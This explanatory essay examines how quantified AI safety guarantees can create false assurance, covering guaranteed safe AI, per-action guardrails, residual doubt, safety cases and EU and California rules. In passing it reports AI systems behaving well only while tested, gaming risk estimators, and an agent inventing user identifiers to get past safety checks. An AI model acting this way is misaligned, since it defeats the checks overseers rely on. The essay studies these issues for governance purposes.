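# False assurance from quantified safety guarantees in AI governance

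## What a quantified safety guarantee claims

A quantified safety guarantee is a claim that, if certain listed assumptions hold, a stated harm or failure has at most a stated probability or size. Unlike an ordinary risk estimate, it is backed by a mathematical proof or a procedure with proven properties. Some AI researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to produce such guarantees so that a regulator can compare the number with a limit. This would help officials, few of whom could judge an AI system by inspecting it, but they might infer more safety from the number than the proof supports.

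Suppose a company selling an AI controller for electricity grids files this statement with a regulator: "The probability that version 3.1 causes a blackout of more than 100,000 homes is at most one in a million per year, provided that the grid behaves as our attached model describes." The statement has the parts that a real guarantee would need, and each part limits what the company is promising.

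The guarantee applies only to the harm it specifies, so it does not cover a blackout of 90,000 homes or a fire at a substation. It also applies to a specific period, and a yearly bound of one in a million permits up to ten in a million over a decade. If a thousand regional grids run the controller, each under the same bound, the chance that at least one of them suffers a blackout covered by the guarantee in a given year may be as high as one in a thousand. An official would want to know whether the legal limit applies to each grid or to all of them together.

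The proof also covers only version 3.1, and it won't cover an updated version until somebody redoes the work. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 programme plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists as unsolved the related problem of giving people who did not produce a proof good reason to trust that it applies to the system in front of them.

The remaining part of the guarantee is its assumptions, which are contained in the closing words about the attached model. The proof establishes that the number follows from these assumptions, but not that they fit the actual grid. If a storm brings down power lines in a pattern that the model leaves out, the company has promised nothing about that case, even though its proof is still valid.

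### Proofs about software and proofs about harm

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Some specifications concern only the software, such as a requirement that a program translated into a new language still compute the same results. Others also involve the system's surroundings. Whether a power grid controller causes a blackout, for example, depends on how the grid responds to its output, so the proof needs a mathematical description of those surroundings, known as a world model.

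*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for proofs of this wider kind. It is a position paper with 17 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it reports no experiments. The framework has three components. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation about how much risk society will accept. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. It should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err towards caution where it simplifies. A verifier then produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If the verifier can show that the AI system's outputs are acceptable, nobody has to understand how the system arrived at them.

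Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. The scale for world models runs from no model (level 0), through a trained black-box simulator (level 1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model (level 5). The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee (level 0), through a standardised set of tests (level 2), to a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check (level 10). For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above.

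The framework's definition of a guarantee is loose enough to include an "asymptotic guarantee", an estimate that converges on a valid bound as it receives more computing time. Such an estimate may still be too low when a regulator reads it. Two developers could therefore both file a "guarantee" under the framework with very different evidence behind it.

One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The model can also include a measure of its own uncertainty. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

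A grid controller that decides once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the formula supports a probability of only about 59% that the controller keeps to its specification all year. To support the company's figure, ε would have to be about two in a trillion. The proven bound also excludes residual doubt, which is the chance that the world model, the specification, the proof or the implementation is wrong. In this example, that chance could be far larger than the number in the filing.

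### A bound for every action

A safety guarantee can apply to a single action, so regulators need not wait for one proof that covers a system's whole working life. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposed checking each action just before an AI agent takes it. He argued that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, and that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. His guardrail would calculate an upper bound on the probability that the proposed action violates a safety specification, and would reject the action if the bound exceeded a threshold.

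Many theories fit the data seen so far, and nobody knows which is true. The guardrail takes the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm and uses that probability. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, this figure cannot be lower than the true probability of harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives, for one version of the guardrail, a minimum for how often the true theory will be among the theories the search keeps. The minimum is 1 − α/P(v\*), where P(v\*) is the weight the true theory receives before any data come in and α is a setting that controls how readily the search discards unlikely theories. With a starting weight of 10% and α at 1%, the guardrail errs on the safe side at least 90% of the time. With α at 10%, the minimum is zero, so there is no guarantee. In practice nobody knows P(v\*),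 because nobody knows which theory is true. The paper's results assume that the starting weights are spread broadly enough.

The team also ran 10,000 episodes of a simple game in which a simulated agent chooses among options, some of which can kill it. One guardrail used the true probabilities of harm, which would not be known in practice. It kept deaths near zero when the threshold was low enough, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent died often, because an agent allowed a risk of up to 10% on every move is unlikely to survive many moves. A regulator therefore can't estimate the annual risk from a per-action threshold without knowing how many actions the system takes in a year.

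These were toy settings, small enough for exact calculation. In larger settings, a neural network would have to approximate the bound, and Bengio lists the possible consequences as open problems. The guardrail might overestimate harm so much that it blocks useful work, or the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### The same figure from a proof, a test or a judgement

A figure of "one in a million" in a regulatory filing could rest on a proof of the kind described above. In that case, the figure can be wrong only if an assumption fails or the proof contains an error.

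A quantified guarantee could also be a statistical estimate from tests. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without an intervention. Testers would need roughly three million miles without one to rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The estimate also stops being valid when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

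Engineers can arrive at low failure rates faster by multiplying. Two redundant components that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million, provided that their failures are independent. The result depends heavily on this independence, and a shared power supply would be enough to break it, because one outage could disable both components.

The figure might instead be an expert's degree of belief. An engineer who puts the risk at one in a million is describing how confident she is, and a colleague with the same files may honestly put it much higher. The usual check on such judgements is backtesting, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events then happened. An event expected once in a million years is too rare for anyone to make that comparison.

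Real figures tend to mix these sources. The grid company's proof may be correct even if its world model uses a storm frequency that one engineer guessed. Bengio's bound requires someone to choose starting weights for the competing theories. So when a developer presents a proven bound, it is worth asking which of its inputs came from tests or opinion.

### How far guarantees reach now

More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also states that current models and methods do not allow strong assurances about how frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, will behave, though it adds that continued work may change this. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who all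 co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, sat on the committee that planned the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it. The admission about current methods carries some weight because it comes partly from people who want the approach to succeed.

The largest public investment discussed here is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million and originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine UK teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees in safety-critical fields.

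The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had halted a competition to build specialised machine-learning systems for the gatekeeper. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's funding. Ammann, who succeeded him, writes that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

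ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and it is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It expects to fund a small number of projects through a further call, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA (2026) says formal methods deliver "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification", which is a more modest guarantee than a bound on harm in the world. ARIA hopes to work on energy grids later, so a filing like the invented one is still some way off. The reasons given for the change concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, so they are weak evidence about whether bounds on harm are achievable.

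Interest outside ARIA is moderate. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important priorities. One co-author disclosed that his start-up stands to gain from that recommendation.

### Four claims about numbers and words

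If developers begin to file such guarantees, the first danger is overtrust, which is relying on a system or a claim more than its reliability warrants. An official may remember "one in a million" but forget the conditions, then cut back on inspections. The result would be false assurance, meaning more confidence in the system's safety than the evidence supports. This is a claim about psychology, and testing it requires comparing numerical guarantees with written ones, because officials might overtrust a confident paragraph just as much as a number.

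Numbers may also become targets. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for hitting it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it applies to their own specifications. A measurable stand-in for "harm" may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it when a capable AI system optimises against it. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimise further. That helps with the AI system, but it doesn't prevent a company from choosing the 100,000-home cut-off because its controller tends to black out 80,000.

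A third criticism is that numbers make weak safety claims look more rigorous than they are. This can mislead even a cautious reader. She may discount the figure heavily and still be unable to tell that it depends entirely on one engineer's guess about storms, because the guess is presented as an input to a theorem.

One argument for using numbers is that verbal probabilities can hide disagreement and make it hard to prove a forecaster wrong. If a company wrote that a major blackout was "very unlikely", two officials could accept the phrase while one took it to mean one in twenty and the other one in ten thousand. After a blackout, the company could say that unlikely things happen. A safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can have the same weakness if its key steps rest on verbal probabilities such as "very low".

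Dalrymple and colleagues argue in favor of quantified guarantees that, in other safety-critical industries, a developer who must meet a probabilistic limit has to state every assumption behind its figure, so the regulator can challenge any of them. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This shows the value of understanding structures, but a defender of numbers also needs evidence that writing the risk down as a number made anyone safer, which the bridge example doesn't provide.

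## Arguments about what the number leaves out

The grid company promised that its controller would cause a major blackout with a probability of at most one in a million per year, provided that the grid behaves as the company's model describes. People who depend on the grid would want to know the probability without that condition. Calculating it from the company's figure takes one line of probability theory and two more numbers, neither of which the company's proof supplies.

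Let A stand for "the assumptions hold", meaning that the world model, the specification, the proof and the implementation are all correct. In any given year A is either true or false, so the chance of harm is the sum of two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The company's proof puts an upper bound on P(harm | A), the chance of a blackout if every assumption holds. P(not A) is the residual doubt, the chance that at least one assumption fails, and P(harm | not A) is the chance of a blackout in that case.

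Suppose outside engineers see a 1% chance that an assumption behind the proof fails, and think the controller would then have a 5% chance of causing a major blackout that year. The case where the assumptions hold adds at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ to the annual risk, and the case where one fails adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about one in 2,000 per year, some 500 times the proven bound.

The company could try to bring this down in several ways, and some help far more than others.

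| What the company does | Proven bound | Residual doubt | Chance of blackout if an assumption fails | Overall risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 5% | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tightens the proof a thousandfold | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 5% | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Checks its assumptions until the doubt halves | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 5% | 2.51 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Adds a backup that limits the damage | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.51 × 10⁻⁴ |

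The tighter proof lowers the overall risk by only about 0.2%, although in a regulatory filing it looks like the greatest improvement. The proven figure would make up half of the total risk only if the residual doubt were as low as about one in 50,000.

### How often careful arguments fail

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this argument for global catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics. They point out that if a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's reasoning being sound. In their example, the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the reasoning is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

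To gauge how large the doubt should be, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in science and medicine. One analysis of a medical research database estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. These rates don't measure how often proofs about machines rest on false assumptions, but they suggest that anyone who claims a residual doubt of one in a million needs to justify it.

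They also say that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how a model can fail when the theory is fine. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

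This division matters for formal verification because a computer-checked proof mainly protects against calculation errors. Suppose the grid company is 99.9% sure of its theory, 99% sure of its model and 99.99% sure of its calculations. Its total doubt is about 1.11%. A proof checker that removed every calculation error would reduce that doubt only to about 1.10%.

One risk assessment shows how hard it is for outsiders to see such doubt. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. An influential analysis used the rate of natural cosmic-ray collisions to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error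 would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

Max Tegmark, later a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis when the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers on any planet will find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year. The flaw was therefore harmless as far as anyone can tell, but the experts who relied on the original figure had no way of knowing that.

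### Objections to the formula

If the argument behind an estimate is flawed, the true risk could be lower or higher than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. But a risk of one in a billion could hardly be any lower, so nearly any correction will be upwards.

Another worry is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. An AI system that controls a power grid has an obvious mechanism for causing blackouts, so the grid company can't dismiss the risk this way.

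A more serious problem is that P(harm | not A) is extremely hard to estimate. If the outside engineers had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the overall risk would have been about 11 times the proven bound instead of 500 times, and no theorem can settle which estimate is right. The formula shows that the proven bound is not the overall risk, but its estimate of the overall risk is only as good as the judgements of P(not A) and P(harm | not A).

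One way to allow for a flaw in a safety argument is to start from an acceptable risk and work backwards. For the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The feared disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Someone would still have to argue for that figure, which the safety report had not done.

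*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how a court would face the same problem. The physicist Mangano had spoken at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. A judge who accepted that number could dismiss the risk, but the number depends on a physical theory, and nobody can be nearly that certain that a physical theory is correct.

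Mangano's published analysis with Giddings gave no probability and concluded that there was no significant risk. It made three arguments. The first was that black holes should decay quickly. The second was that if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. The third was that even if both of those points were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out rapid destruction of the Earth. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. A regulator should probably prefer three such arguments to one proof that ends in a very small probability, provided that the arguments don't share an assumption.

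### Rewriting the guarantee

The grid company's original filing did mention its model, but gave no indication of how much might depend on it. A fuller version would read:

"We have proved that, if the assumptions listed in the annex hold, the probability that version 3.1 will cause a blackout of more than 100,000 homes is at most one in a million per year. Our outside reviewers estimate a 1% chance that an assumption fails during the year, and a 5% chance of such a blackout if one does. These two figures are judgements, and together they imply an overall risk of about one in 2,000 per year."

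An official would compare the last figure with the legal limit. If the limit were one in 100,000, the company would have to argue that its residual doubt was below about one in 5,000, or show that a backup system would prevent most of the blackouts.

The new wording also makes it easier to hold the company to account. A blackout caused by a storm outside the model would not have proved the original guarantee wrong, just as it would not have disproved a verbal claim such as "very unlikely". Under the rewritten filing, that blackout would count as evidence against the reviewers' figures of 1% and 5%.

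### Confidence in a whole safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried out one method that reviewers could use when they have to put a figure on residual doubt. The safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby developed the method, called Assurance 2.0. It first checks the logic of a safety case, then assigns a probability to each basic claim and combines these probabilities into an overall confidence in the conclusion.

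Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if an AI system enabled a new type of attack, the developer would notice and take the system offline within seven days. That requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more days, and the developer to shut the system down within one more day. Each of these three claims needs evidence and a justification for using it, and another justification connects the three claims to the conclusion, so there are seven probabilities to assign.

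They then asked how high the seven would have to be for 95% confidence in the conclusion, if all seven were equal to some value p. One calculation, the sum of doubts, adds up the chances that each component is wrong:

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

The other multiplies the seven probabilities together:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. The product is exact only if the components are independent, which they probably aren't, since the same team and budget may be behind all three claims. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but the sum doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related.

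They expect 99.3% confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment, and a complete safety case would contain many more claims. Even 95% would not support a very low bound. If the grid company had 95% confidence in its assumptions, and the chance of a blackout if they failed stayed at 5%, the overall risk would be about one in 400 per year.

The method can also penalise detail. Every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a developer who spells out forty careful steps may score worse than one who makes five vague ones. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to compensate by adjusting the result upwards by hand, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

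Still, Barrett and colleagues recommend the exercise because it makes people examine every part of the argument and helps them decide what to investigate first. With invented starting values, they calculated a confidence of 17% in the fragment. Settling the doubt about whether monitoring would spot new attacks in time raised this to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether managers under pressure would switch the system off raised it only to 20%. A safety team could use that comparison to plan its work without showing either percentage to a regulator. This benefit comes from the process of quantifying, so it would not justify much trust in the final number.

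### Whether a world model can be good enough

Residual doubt might be small enough to ignore if developers could build excellent world models. In his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that they can't, at least for the AI threats that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the framework against his criticism. It also addresses Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but quotes mostly from Dickson.

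Dickson's main point is that proofs apply to symbols, and that any guarantee about the physical world is about a simplified and uncertain representation of it. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the program.

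The reply is that the guarantees are indeed about models, but a model can be inexact and still safe to rely on if it errs in the right direction. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof can use that prediction as long as the real temperature does stay below 50. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because everything that can happen falls within the range it allows.

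A more cautious model raises P(A) in the formula, since reality is less likely to fall outside a wider range, but the system may then have to refuse useful actions. The reply proposes screening DNA by checking whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, and acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Dickson could still object that somebody has to know the range is wide enough. The grid company would need to know the worst storm its network could face, which is the kind of fact it may already have got wrong.

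As evidence that simplified models can work, the reply cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most of the humans it was meant to beat. But the reply acknowledges that the approximation came with no certified limit on its error. A model can be useful without such a limit, but a safety guarantee requires one.

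The reply is more promising on what to do after a model fails. A monitor could compare the system's surroundings with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler, more conservative system when they diverge. The proof would then need to cover only a couple of steps ahead at a time, showing that the advanced controller never takes the grid to a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would last only for short periods, since a short guarantee may be enough if a safe fallback is always available. Such a backup would lower P(harm | not A), the quantity in the table's last row, if the monitor detects the failure in time and the backup doesn't depend on the same mistaken assumption.

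Part of the dispute is over what advocates have promised. Dickson takes them to be claiming failure rates of 0%, and says rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable aim. The reply denies promising "100% safety" and says a proven upper bound on a probability is a legitimate kind of guarantee. Both sides agree that the number holds relative to a model. They disagree about whether AI tools will help people build good enough models soon enough, and neither side can yet demonstrate that it is right.

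Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The reply suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, both of which are still proposals.

According to the reply, the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. An official who hears that "guaranteed safe AI" exists could easily miss that restriction, since chatbots are the AI systems most people know.

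### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

A specification can fail even when the world model is good. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. In one benchmark it discusses, GPT-4o, now an old model, translated ordinary-language descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output followed the rules of that language 96.1% of the time but expressed the intended problem only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A verifier using one of these mistranslations could correctly find no violation in an unsafe plan.

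Newer models may do much better, and careful developers would have people check the translation. A mistranslation is still dangerous, because the proof contains no error for a reviewer to find. The reply to Dickson makes the fair point that people can inspect a written specification, unlike the values a model absorbs in training. That helps only if someone who knows enough about the field, such as grids or medicine, reads the specification.

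Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a safety layer blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. In most settings the agent still completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it kept inventing user identifiers to get past the checks. Many of the remaining tasks got stuck, so they did not all end in harm. But a regulator who saw only the 94% figure would have a poor idea of how the system performed.

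The reviewers warn of a "completeness illusion", in which a certificate that an agent meets a particular specification leads people to expect safety in general. The warning is plausible, but it is the reviewers' own argument, and they cite no experiment in which people read such a certificate and trusted a system too much. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the nine main claims in their review, including the translation figures and the 94% result.

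### Forecasts, legitimacy and the appeal of numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the use of numbers more generally, accusing forecasters of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". Their argument is about forecasts of human extinction from AI, which come with no proof, so it doesn't automatically apply to quantified guarantees.

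Some critics say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: from the record of similar events, from a reliable theory or from personal judgement. There are no events similar to extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

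A proven bound does better on this test because it comes from a theory that anyone with the training can examine. The criticism does apply to the rest of the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can use a model to work out how likely that model is to be wrong, or how great the danger would be if it were. Those two quantities are P(not A) and P(harm | not A). The rewritten guarantee is therefore a more honest statement than the original, but its headline figure depends much more on opinion.

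A reviewer's track record would not reveal whether those opinions were any good either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another. The grid company's reviewers could therefore exaggerate small risks for their whole careers without anyone detecting it from their scores.

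The argument from legitimacy is that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials limit the release of AI models because of a forecast, they must be able to explain the forecast to those who lose out. A safety guarantee is usually used to get permission for a system, not to restrict one. But permission also imposes risks on people. If the system helps run a power grid, for example, households bear the risk of a blackout without having agreed to the company's assumptions. The same duty to explain seems to apply. A proof can help to meet it by giving the public a list of assumptions to dispute, though few households could do much with the list unless someone translated it into plain language.

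Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to use numbers still rely on judgements about likelihood, and only make those judgements harder to see. The essay itself offers some support for this, since its claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction is also a claim about probability. A reader's comment beneath the essay asks how anyone can be confident of that claim if the risk is so uncertain. Numbers would at least show how far two people disagree, and what evidence would change each one's mind. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk management commonly has to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice.

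These replies make a convincing case for writing estimates down, but not for a government treating a contested estimate as a measurement, which is what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. For the grid, a sensible compromise would be to publish the reviewers' separate estimates of the residual doubt. If one reviewer said 0.1% and another said 10%, officials would learn more from seeing both than from an agreed 1%.

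Officials may not want to publish that disagreement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers largely because other people distrust their judgement. An official with a secure position can defend a decision as expert judgement, but one who faces hostile politicians, companies or courts is safer following a calculation, because the decision then appears to come from a rule rather than a person. Porter's examples include the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed more formal cost-benefit analysis as powerful opponents challenged its plans for rivers and dams.

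Porter's evidence is historical and concerns money more than probabilities of harm, so it can't show how AI regulators will behave. If he is right, though, the demand for quantified guarantees will be strongest where regulators are weakest, regardless of how good the guarantees are. A regulator under attack for approving the controller would find "one in a million, mathematically proven" much easier to defend than "one in 2,000, according to reviewers who disagree", so it would have a reason to leave out the second figure.

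## What AI laws and developers' risk reports state

The first laws on advanced AI mostly don't require numerical estimates of risk, though Porter's claim that weak regulators turn to numbers suggests they might have. The rules in the EU and California include many figures for computing power, company revenue, deaths and deadlines, but they let developers describe the probability of a catastrophe in words.

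### What developers have to file

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk" from its model. It can give the estimate in numbers, as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or in words, by calling the risk "moderate" or by calling the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high".

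The Code therefore requires developers to report a probability but lets them state it in words. If one developer reported "1–2%" and another reported "unlikely", both would comply. The AI Office, the EU body that receives the reports, could not tell from those entries whether the two developers disagreed.

The estimate also doesn't have to determine whether a model is released. A developer may release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it judges this against tiers that it wrote itself. The tiers must be measurable, and they measure the model's capabilities. Adding risk estimates to them is optional. For the power grid, a tier might be "the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in grid-control software without human help". Testers can check whether a model has reached that tier, but this doesn't establish whether the chance of a major blackout is then one in a thousand or one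 in a million. The developer may describe that risk in prose rather than as a number.

The Georgetown research centre CSET points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release. They can still revise the framework that contains the tiers if they log what changed and why.

Parts of the Code address the residual doubt that a proven bound leaves out. Developers must include a safety margin that accounts for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large this margin must be. In the grid example, the doubt multiplied the risk by about 500, but a developer could describe a margin of either 2 times or 500 times as "appropriate".

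Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. This description is much like the annex of assumptions in the rewritten grid filing. The Code requires it without setting a probabilistic limit, although Dalrymple and colleagues argued that such a limit forces developers to state their assumptions.

The Code lists quantified guarantees as one of eight examples of safety measures, describing them as "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". No developer has to use them, and the entry gives no test for what counts as "high-assurance". If a company filed a proven bound, the AI Office would have to decide for itself how far to trust the assumptions. It may not have enough staff for that, since the experts who led the Code's drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to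 100 people.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets several numerical thresholds and deadlines. The enacted text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

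The law describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material risk". Large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law's definition of catastrophe also has gaps like those in a formal specification. It covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It would probably not cover a blackout that killed 60 people because a model wrongly forecast electricity demand.

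SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This ban is easier to enforce against numbers than against verbal descriptions. Suppose a developer publishes that a risk is "very low" while its own staff put it at 3%. A prosecutor would have to argue that 3% is not very low. If the developer had published "below 0.1%", the internal estimate would directly contradict it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore recommend describing the risk in words.

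### What an outside audit proves

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Under the enacted law, large developers only have to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved in their assessments.

California passed another AI law a year later, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, but the law prescribes none. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses,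 as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The agency must say on its website that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system, which should help prevent false assurance among people who read the statement.

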